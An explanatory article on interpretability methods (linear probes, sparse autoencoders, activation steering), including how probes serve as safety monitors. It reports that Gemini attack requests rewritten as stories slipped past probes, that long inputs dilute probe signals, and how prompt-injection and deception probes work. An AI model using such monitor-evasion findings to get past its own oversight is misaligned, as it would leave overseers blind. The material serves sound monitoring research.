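# Sparse autoencoders, probes and activation steering as complementary tools for model internals

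## Activations, directions, and the difference between reading and changing them

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms those lists through dozens of layers, and converts the final list into a prediction of the next word. Researchers apply linear probes, sparse autoencoders and activation steering to the lists in between. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept chosen in advance, such as "harmful intent" or "written in French". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks the numbers into thousands of recurring components without labels from people. Activation steering changes what the model writes by altering the numbers while it runs. All three techniques belong to interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, and depend on a few facts about the transformer, the architecture of nearly every current language model.

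### One token through a transformer

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the text "The bar closes at", for example, each word might be one token. A lookup table, the embedding, supplies a starting vector for each token, and "bar" gets the same starting vector wherever it occurs. The model then keeps one running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads the vector and adds something to it, and each addition stays in place unless a later layer cancels it. At any depth, the vector therefore equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. It has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

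Each layer makes two additions. Its attention block brings in information from other token positions, and its feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Write h for the vector at one position. If one leaves out the normalisation steps, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a layer computes:

h_mid = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

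h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

GPT-3 repeats this through 96 layers. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at "at" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

Information in such a model flows only forward along the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The vector at "bar" is identical in both sentences at every layer, because the words that determine its meaning come later. Finding out from the model's internals which kind of bar the sentence is about requires looking at a later token. A claim about an "activation" is therefore always about the vector h at a particular layer and position.

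### Neurons, directions and superposition

Interpreting an activation one number at a time is unlikely to work in the residual stream, because no single coordinate there has a special status. One could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. The hidden units of the MLP, or neurons, are different because each passes through its own non-linear function. Some neurons do respond to one recognisable thing, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this seems rare in large language models, where a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts.

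The usual explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis. This is the claim that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is a weighted sum of such directions:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here a₁ is the direction for the first concept and z₁ is how strongly the current text expresses it. Most of the weights are zero for any given text, since a sentence about tennis involves few of the concepts a model can represent. A neuron is one axis of the space, and the concept directions need not line up with the axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that one coordinate can overlap with several meaningful directions.

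There may also be far more directions than axes. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors trained a very small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because activity along one direction looks like faint activity along the neighbouring ones. The interference is tolerable when features are rare, since two neighbouring features then seldom occur together.

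The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so superposition has much more room in a large model than in a two-dimensional example. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how many dimensions are needed to store m features when at most k are active at once. If a weighted sum must recover each feature to within a fixed error, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and they prove that the minimum is not much lower. Squaring m only doubles this figure, whereas doubling k quadruples it. A non-linear method of recovery needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions, so a model could in principle store features as directions but pack them too tightly for a linear probe to read.

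Researchers disagree about how well real models fit this picture. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. They point out that the weak version is almost impossible to disprove, because any counterexample can be dismissed as not one of the "some". They propose stating the hypothesis for one model, one layer, one concept and one set of data at a time. The choice of concept can make a large difference. In one example from the survey, which used a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for "black piece" and "white piece" were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

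There is also recent evidence that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reasoned that if this is true, larger SAEs should keep finding the common directions and add rarer ones. In two large embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with some 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE the researchers trained, up to 131,072 features. That is hard to explain if SAE features are arbitrary, though two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point still learn partly different features.

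The best-known exception to the strong version is the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several models place the seven days in calendar order around a circle, which takes two dimensions. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and moved the position on the circle from one day to another. They also set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, so that other traces of the original day could not interfere. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether points on the circle between Wednesday and Thursday stand for times of day. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the activation halfway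 along the circle towards the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large shift along a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the circle is real but holds seven separate states, and that the points between them have no meaning.

### Reading and changing

Most work with probes and steering nevertheless assumes that one direction per concept is a good enough approximation, and it then needs only two operations. Reading an activation means computing a score w·h: multiply each entry of h by the matching entry of a vector w, and add up the results. Changing an activation means replacing h with

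h′ = h + αv

where v is a steering vector and the number α, the steering strength, sets how far to push. The model then carries on from h′ as if its own layers had produced it.

The simplest way to compute either vector is difference in means, which takes the average activation on examples that have the concept and subtracts the average on examples that lack it. Suppose activations had only two entries and the concept were "written in French". Two French sentences give (5, 1) and (3, 3), with mean (4, 2). Two English sentences give (2, 0) and (0, 2), with mean (1, 1). The difference in means is (3, 1).

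This vector can be used for reading by setting w = (3, 1) and giving each new sentence a score. Suppose three new French sentences have activations (4, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 3), and three new English ones have (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, −1). The French scores are 13, 11 and 6, and the English scores are 7, 3 and −1. The French sentence scores higher in eight of the nine possible French-English pairs. That fraction, 0.89, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be calculated without choosing how high a score must be to count as French. For the same reason, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a previously chosen cut-off will work on new data.

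A good score on new sentences of the same kind can also mislead. If every French example was a recipe and every English example was a contract, the difference in means mixes language with subject matter, and testing on new French recipes and English contracts won't reveal this. Testing on French contracts and English recipes will, because it is an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ in kind from the data used to build the detector.

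Steering with the same vector, v = (3, 1), at α = 1 moves the English activation from (1, 0) to (4, 1) and raises its French score from 3 to 13. This increase follows from the arithmetic and would happen even if no later layer responded to the direction, so a test of steering has to measure the model's output rather than the probe's score.

The same vector can be used to read a concept from an activation and to insert it, but it may not do both well. Garg and his co-authors illustrate this with the concepts "cat" and "happy". To put numbers on their example, if cat adds (1, 0) to the activation and happy adds (1, 1), then a text about a happy cat has the activation (2, 1). Reading it with cat's own direction, (1, 0), gives 2, which is too high because happiness also adds to the score. Reading it with (1, −1) correctly gives 1, and would do so however happy the text was. But adding (1, 0)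 to an activation inserts only cat, while adding (1, −1) inserts cat twice over and removes happiness. A vector reads a concept accurately only if it is perpendicular to the directions that *other* concepts add.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) go further in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, arguing that w and v are different kinds of mathematical object that happen to be stored in the same format. For example, if we change units so that the first entry of every activation becomes ten times larger, the first entry of v must also grow tenfold to produce the same shift, but the first entry of w must shrink to a tenth to produce the same score.

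### Present, used, controllable

Reading and changing activations raise three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the activations contain information about a concept, whether the model uses that information to produce its output, and whether people can control the model's behaviour through it.

A model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can read from its activations. On one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe recovered the correct answer from the final layer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered wrongly, 37 times the rate of chance. The months of the year form a circle much like the weekday one, and in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B computes with it. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same machinery as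 for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 into February, rather than moving around the circle. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". This need not contradict Engels and colleagues, who intervened on the token that names the day or month. The circle may well store which month the question mentions even if the model doesn't calculate with it.

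Low probe accuracy also doesn't show that a model isn't using the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, the tokens covering the objects influenced the model's count, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from those tokens, but they no longer influenced the answer.

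To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, one has to intervene. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends selectively removing or altering the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. Elazar and colleagues did this with language models in 2021 and called it amnesic probing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts their finding that a probe's accuracy on a property does not necessarily reflect how much the task depends on that property.

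Showing that a model uses a direction is different from being able to control the model through it. Feucht and colleagues had good evidence that the model uses the number features they found, but they had to scale those features up by a factor of ten to steer its answers. Conversely, a large enough change along a direction may alter the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that an edited activation may not resemble any that the model would produce by itself. Successful steering therefore proves that a direction can control the output, but only suggests that the model normally uses it.

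A linear probe tests whether a concept that someone has named and labelled is present in the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also tests for presence, but it doesn't start from a named concept. It proposes a list of directions that recur in the activations, and people then have to work out what each one stands for. Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Each SAE feature has an encoder direction that detects it, like w, and a decoder direction that writes it, like v, so the same feature can be used for steering. Activation steering tests whether changing the activations can control the output. None of the three tools directly tests whether the model uses the information. Steering comes closest, and it comes closer still when the edit removes a piece of information, or swaps in a value the model produces on ordinary text, and the experimenter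 has predicted in advance how the output should change.

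## Linear probes: how they are trained and what their accuracy shows

Training a linear probe takes little more than labelled examples and access to a model's activations. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method in 2016 to study image-recognition networks, and for years researchers used it mainly to find out what a network represents at each layer. AI companies now also run probes on live traffic, for example to detect users seeking help with a cyberattack.

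### Training a probe

Training a probe starts with labeled examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They had GPT-4o invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations and write messages about them in several languages, tones and lengths. They removed ambiguous cases, as well as messages that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial".

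Next, they ran every message through Llama-3.3-70B and stored the residual stream vector at each token, which has 8,192 entries. The model stayed unchanged throughout. They chose a layer by cross-validation, splitting the training data into five parts, then training a probe on four and testing it on the fifth until each part had been tested once. Accuracy rose until about layer 30 of 80 and then slowly fell, and they settled on layer 31. Others take a layer near the middle.

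Suppose for now that each example i supplies one vector hᵢ and a label yᵢ, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Logistic regression converts the score w·hᵢ + b into a probability:

pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Training then searches for the w and b that make this loss as small as possible:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

A score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. The example then adds 0.13 to the sum if the concept is present and 2.13 if it is absent, so confident mistakes add the most. The last term is regularisation, which penalises large weights. Without this penalty, 8,192 weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples perfectly, including a random one.

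Logistic regression can find a better reading direction than difference in means. In the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", suppose the training set contains every combination of the two equally often. The difference in means for "cat" is then (1, 0), and readings along this direction also change with happiness. Logistic regression moves towards (1, −1), where happiness has no effect on the reading, but it can only do this if the training examples vary in happiness. Researchers sometimes train probes on SAE features instead of raw activations, or reuse w as a steering vector.

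A probe also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. Setting the threshold so that the probe flags a fixed share of normal traffic, such as 1%, requires no positive examples. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*) instead chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed cyberattack requests a weight of 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions a weight of 2. The final test should use data from a different source than the training data. McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic messages and tested on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations involving software tools, where the average AUROC was above 0.91.

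### One score for many tokens

A conversation has as many activations as it has tokens, so a probe has to combine, or pool, them. Write sⱼ = w·hⱼ for the score at token j. The common choices are:

- **Last token:** use only the final score.
- **Mean:** average all the scores.
- **Maximum:** use the highest score.
- **Attention:** learn a second vector q, give token j the weight aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ), and compute Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ. The weights add up to 1, and q determines which tokens count most.

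McKenzie and colleagues found that attention and mean pooling worked well on the high-stakes data, while using only the last token consistently worked badly. A likely reason is that the stakes of a conversation usually depend on all of it.

Averaging a probe's token scores can hide a harmful request in a long input. Suppose a ten-token request for malware scores 5 at every token, and the 990 tokens of harmless code around it score −1 each. The mean is −0.94, so a probe with its threshold at zero misses a request that it would have caught if the request had appeared alone. Taking the maximum gives 5 and catches the request, but then one odd token can cause a false alarm. If that happens once in 100,000 harmless tokens, a harmless prompt of a million tokens will contain about ten such tokens. Attention pooling can fail in the same way as the mean, because many small weights may together outweigh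 a few large ones.

Kramár and colleagues encountered this problem in Gemini, which accepts inputs of about a million tokens. They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on similar requests buried in large amounts of code. They designed two new kinds of pooling. MultiMax scores every token with several learned vectors, called heads, and adds up the highest score from each head. The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average inside every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The attention, MultiMax and rolling probes first pass the activations through a small neural network, so they are not strictly linear.

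| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
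| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The rolling probe does nearly as well as an attention probe trained on long prompts, which took 22 times as much compute to train. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs also found variants of MultiMax. The linear probe may look worse here than it should because the researchers had tuned their training settings for larger probes. On a set of public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression. Even with better training, though, averaging over a million tokens would still dilute the signal from a short request.

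### Probes as monitors

A probe is appealing as a monitor because it needs far less computation than the alternative, which is to have a second language model read every conversation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, a million times as many. This comparison assumes that the monitored model is running anyway, so obtaining its activations takes no extra computation.

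The probe ranked conversations about as well as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but it did worse when false alarms had to be rare. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. Neither is accurate enough to block users automatically. The researchers therefore recommend a cascade, in which the probe screens every conversation and a language model examines those with inconclusive probe scores. One such system matched a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor while running that monitor on only 40% of conversations. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used also improved the probe considerably.

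The Gemini researchers built a cascade that uses the probe's classification when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and otherwise prompts Gemini to classify the input. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. This work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. Determined attackers remain a problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attack requests as stories, the rolling probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

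### How many examples a probe needs

The number of training examples a probe needs depends heavily on the concept. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. Probes for high-stakes situations stopped improving at 110–170 examples, while probes for whether a reply follows the user's instructions needed at least 350. The difference came mostly from how varied each concept is. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation scored an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for the same test on instruction following. A probe that has learned to spot unjustified refusals may not recognise a reply that contradicts its source.

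Examples of the most worrying behaviour may be much scarcer than this. A developer could have millions of records of a model behaving well and three of it deceiving someone. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, simulated this with spam detection and with a test of whether a model's answers contradict its own beliefs. They compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on the same few positives and all available negatives, with the loss weighted to compensate for the imbalance. With one to ten positives, using all 1,750 negatives in the spam task raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it raised the share of spam caught by 9 percentage points. In the honesty task, with 340 negatives, the gains were 0.055 and 3 percentage points. With 50 or more positives,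 the gain in AUROC nearly disappeared.

Doubling the number of positive examples with new ones written by GPT-4o-mini helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Using it to multiply them by ten or twenty made the probes worse, probably because they began to detect GPT-4o-mini's style. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, those trained with all the negative examples caught slightly less spam. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, so success with a few spam emails doesn't guarantee success with a few cases of subtle deception.

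### Confounded labels

A probe may learn something other than the concept on its label, as with the French recipes and English contracts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) gives an unusually clear example. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in text an AI agent will read, such as an email. Researchers usually train injection probes on simulated attacks. The positive examples are moments when the agent has just read the injected text, and the negative examples are other moments in the same runs. Kale and Vishwanath gave a classifier only seven numbers, which described the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. Without the model's activations or the words themselves, the classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.98, close to that of the real probes.

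They then compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the injection, and with a harmless notice formatted like the attack. At the default threshold, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean moments and 98% of the harmless notices. Training new probes with such cases added as negatives cut these figures to 17% and 11%. The new probes also raised few false alarms in applications absent from the training data. But at the same threshold, they caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text in those applications, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

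Probes for truth have had similar trouble with shortcuts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early ones failed on simple negations, which suggests that they had learned something that only correlated with truth in their training data. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a harmless question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after they deleted the word "emergency". As a safeguard, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) recommends comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only the text, on prompts whose words don't give the label away. If the two do equally well, the activations have added nothing.

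### Control tasks and the argument about mutual information

Even with clean labels, a high score may reflect the probe's own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might have tag 17 wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can only get them right by memorising which word goes with which tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's part-of-speech accuracy minus its random-tag accuracy.

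A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on real tags was weak evidence about ELMo, because the network learned the random tags almost as well. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because the first layer makes the word itself easier to identify.

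Researchers still use random labels, often in a weaker form. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports probes with accuracies of 0.69 to 0.91 on a three-way task, which fell to about 0.33, or chance, when the labels were shuffled. Almost any probe should show this drop, since shuffled labels follow no rule that could carry over to new examples. The check can reveal that test data leaked into the training set, but not that there is a confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) stays closer to the original idea. Its probes separate successful from failed states in a model's chain of reasoning, and success is more common at some positions than at others. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so a probe can still score well by learning which positions tend to succeed. The real probes beat this control by an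 average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another.

Hewitt and Liang's preference for simple probes drew an objection from information theory. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that if the aim is to find out how much information a representation R contains about a label T, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information:

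I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The mutual information between a label T and a model's activations R is H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A weak probe underestimates this quantity, so one should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. The model computes its activations from the text, and this processing can't add information about the label. It also loses none if different sentences produce different activations, as they almost certainly do. By this measure, the activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence.

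The success of a powerful enough probe doesn't show what the model has achieved, because the probe could work out a sentence's grammar by itself from activations that only identify the words. Atticus Geiger makes the same point in the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a proper definition of how easy information is to extract. Limiting the probe to a weighted sum of the activation gives a rough definition. A linear probe's success indicates that the model has put the information into a form that needs very little further work. The model's own later layers also begin by taking weighted sums of the activation.

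### Removing the information

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information that a probe can read. They studied BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear classifier to detect a grammatical property from BERT's activations, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label, then had BERT predict words from the edited activations. Because deleting any directions can impair BERT's predictions, they also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison.

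Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random information cut it only to 89.7%. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. BERT may have used phrase boundaries only in earlier layers. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing the property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

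The method has since changed because repeated deletion removes too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments. In two of them, random deletion did more harm than deleting the property, so those results were not evidence of what BERT used. They then tried mean projection, which removes only one difference-in-means direction per class. For grammatical relations such as subject and object, this deleted 41 directions instead of 779. Accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random deletion. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but much less than the original drop to 7% suggested.

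As a shortcut, many researchers delete only the direction that their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a two-number example to show why this can leave the information in place. If an activation stores the same value twice, as (y, y), a probe may read only the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. In small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, a newly trained probe regained the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. When the information survives the deletion, the size of the effect on the model's output doesn't show whether the model needs that information.

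Jiang therefore goes back to repeated deletion, with random deletions of the same size as a control. In two small pretrained models, repeated deletion removed 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy on the task, while the random deletions removed less than 3%. In the pretrained models, probes also read the information best several blocks after the layer where deleting it did the most damage. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy, as most people do, therefore finds a good place for a detector but not necessarily the place where the model relies on the information.

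### What a probe can establish

With good controls, an accurate linear probe shows that a single weighted sum of one layer's activations can extract a labelled concept, on data like the test data. This is enough for a monitor, which only has to give correct warnings, but not enough to explain the model's behaviour. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a probe's failure as weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a non-linear form or at another layer or token.

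A probe learns its concept entirely from its training examples, so a high-stakes probe trained on GPT-4o's labels may learn GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. McKenzie and colleagues also point out that developers who use probes for monitoring have to decide in advance which concepts matter and collect data for each one, so no probe will be trained to detect a risk they overlook.

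## Sparse autoencoders: how they find features and what they miss

Because SAEs need no labelled examples, they can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. However, they miss or distort some of the concepts in the activations, and a feature's label can be convincing even when the feature doesn't reflect anything the model has learned.

### How an SAE learns its features

Training starts with a large collection of activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran 500 million tokens of web text through Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and trained SAEs on the residual stream activations at layer 12. Each activation had 2,304 entries, and each SAE had 73,728 features, 32 times as many. Training each SAE took about 12 hours on a single GPU.

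An SAE converts an activation h into a list of feature activations z, and then converts z back into an approximation of h:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of W_enc is one feature's encoder direction, which gives the feature a score. The function σ sets most of the scores to zero. Each column of W_dec is a feature's decoder direction, and ĥ adds up the decoder directions of the active features, weighted by z, plus the constant vector b_dec. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

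L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the feature activations. Without it, an SAE this wide could rebuild its input perfectly from meaningless features. The standard recipe also fixes the length of every decoder direction at 1. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues explain in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that without this constraint, training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the decoder directions, without making z any sparser.

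A small example shows what the penalty does. Suppose activations have two entries, and that a text adds (3, 0) if it is in French and (0, 4) if it is a recipe. One SAE has a feature for French, with decoder direction (1, 0), and a feature for recipes, with decoder direction (0, 1). A second SAE has the same two features plus one for French recipes, with decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). Both have b_dec = 0.

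| Text | h | z with two features | z with three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| French contract | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| English recipe | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4, 0) |
| French recipe | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (0, 0, 5) |

Both SAEs rebuild all three activations exactly, but on the French recipe the penalty is 7λ with two features and only 5λ with three, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). An encoder can produce these values. For example, weights of (5/3, 5/4) and a bias of −5 give the third feature a score of 5 on French recipes and 0 on the other texts, while weights of (1, −3/4) keep the French feature at zero on French recipes. Training therefore favours the three-feature SAE, even though the model represents a French recipe as French plus recipe. As a result, the feature that people would label "French" doesn't activate on French recipes.

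SAE designs differ mainly in σ. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, but it needs the penalty to keep z sparse. The penalty also makes the active features too weak, an effect known as shrinkage. On the French contract the loss is (3 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 3 − λ/2 rather than z = 3. Rajamanoharan and colleagues largely removed shrinkage by calculating which features are active separately from how active they are. Their SAEs needed about half as many active features for similar reconstruction quality. TopK keeps only the k highest scores and needs no penalty. BatchTopK applies the same limit to the average over a batch, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds that feature's learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Its penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their values.

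The designer also chooses the width (the number of features) and the L0 (the average number of features active on a token). A wider SAE can represent more concepts and tends to represent more specific ones. A higher L0 makes the reconstruction more accurate but means more features to interpret on each token. L0 also changes what the features detect. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) searched SAEs for features that detect the first letter of a word. At a low L0, these features rarely activated on words with a different first letter but missed many words with the right one. At a high L0, the reverse was true. The best compromise was an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50–100 in the second half.

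### How features get their names

An SAE has far too many features for people to inspect, so researchers usually ask a language model to describe them. In a typical procedure, Korznikov and colleagues randomly chose 200 features, collected up to 15 texts on which each was most active, and asked GPT-4o-mini for a short description of each feature. They then gave another copy of GPT-4o-mini the description and 100 texts, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to pick out those that did. The feature's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5. In a variant called fuzzing, researchers highlight particular tokens in the text and ask the model whether the feature is active on them.

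In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) scored a description of every feature in two SAEs of about 32,000 features each. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the descriptions scored above 0.8. One of the best, which scored 0.94, described adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes".

A description with a high score can still be too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to French recipes and a language model labels it "French". The label correctly predicts that the feature will be active on all 50 activating texts and inactive on nearly all the randomly chosen ones, because few of those are in French. The score is close to 1, and it would fall only if the test included French texts that aren't recipes, such as contracts.

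A label may also be wrong because it rests on an unrepresentative set of texts. A description of the texts with the highest activations may not fit those with weaker ones, so Paulo and Belrose gave their language model 40 examples from the whole range of activations. Jørgensen and Hansen mention earlier work in which a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset used to study it. They avoid machine-written descriptions by using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they look for a feature that is active on most posts with the tag and on few others. This method penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow, but it can only supply labels that people have already given to texts.

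Averaging interpretability scores over randomly chosen features can make an SAE look more interpretable than it is. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave an extreme example in 2025, in which most features respond to particular pairs of words while a few uninterpretable ones do the reconstruction. Suppose 99,000 features are each active on one token in 100,000 and score 0.9, while 1,000 features are each active on one token in 20 and score 0.5. The simple average is 0.90. But about 50 of the roughly 51 features active on a typical token come from the group of 1,000, so the average weighted by frequency is 0.51.

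Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages. They found that real TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have features that are active on a large share of tokens and often seem uninterpretable. Adding a penalty for features active on more than about 10% of tokens removed most of them from JumpReLU SAEs but made reconstruction slightly worse.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

No SAE rebuilds a real model's activations exactly. One common measure of reconstruction quality is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the activations. Korznikov and colleagues' JumpReLU SAE reached 0.85 with 160 active features per token, so 15% of the variance was unexplained.

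Researchers also measure loss recovered, by replacing h with ĥ while the language model runs and checking how much worse it predicts text. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the reconstruction and 12 with the activation set to zero. The SAE has then recovered (12 − 2.2)/(12 − 2), or 98%, of the loss. The figure is high partly because setting the activation to zero raises the loss so much.

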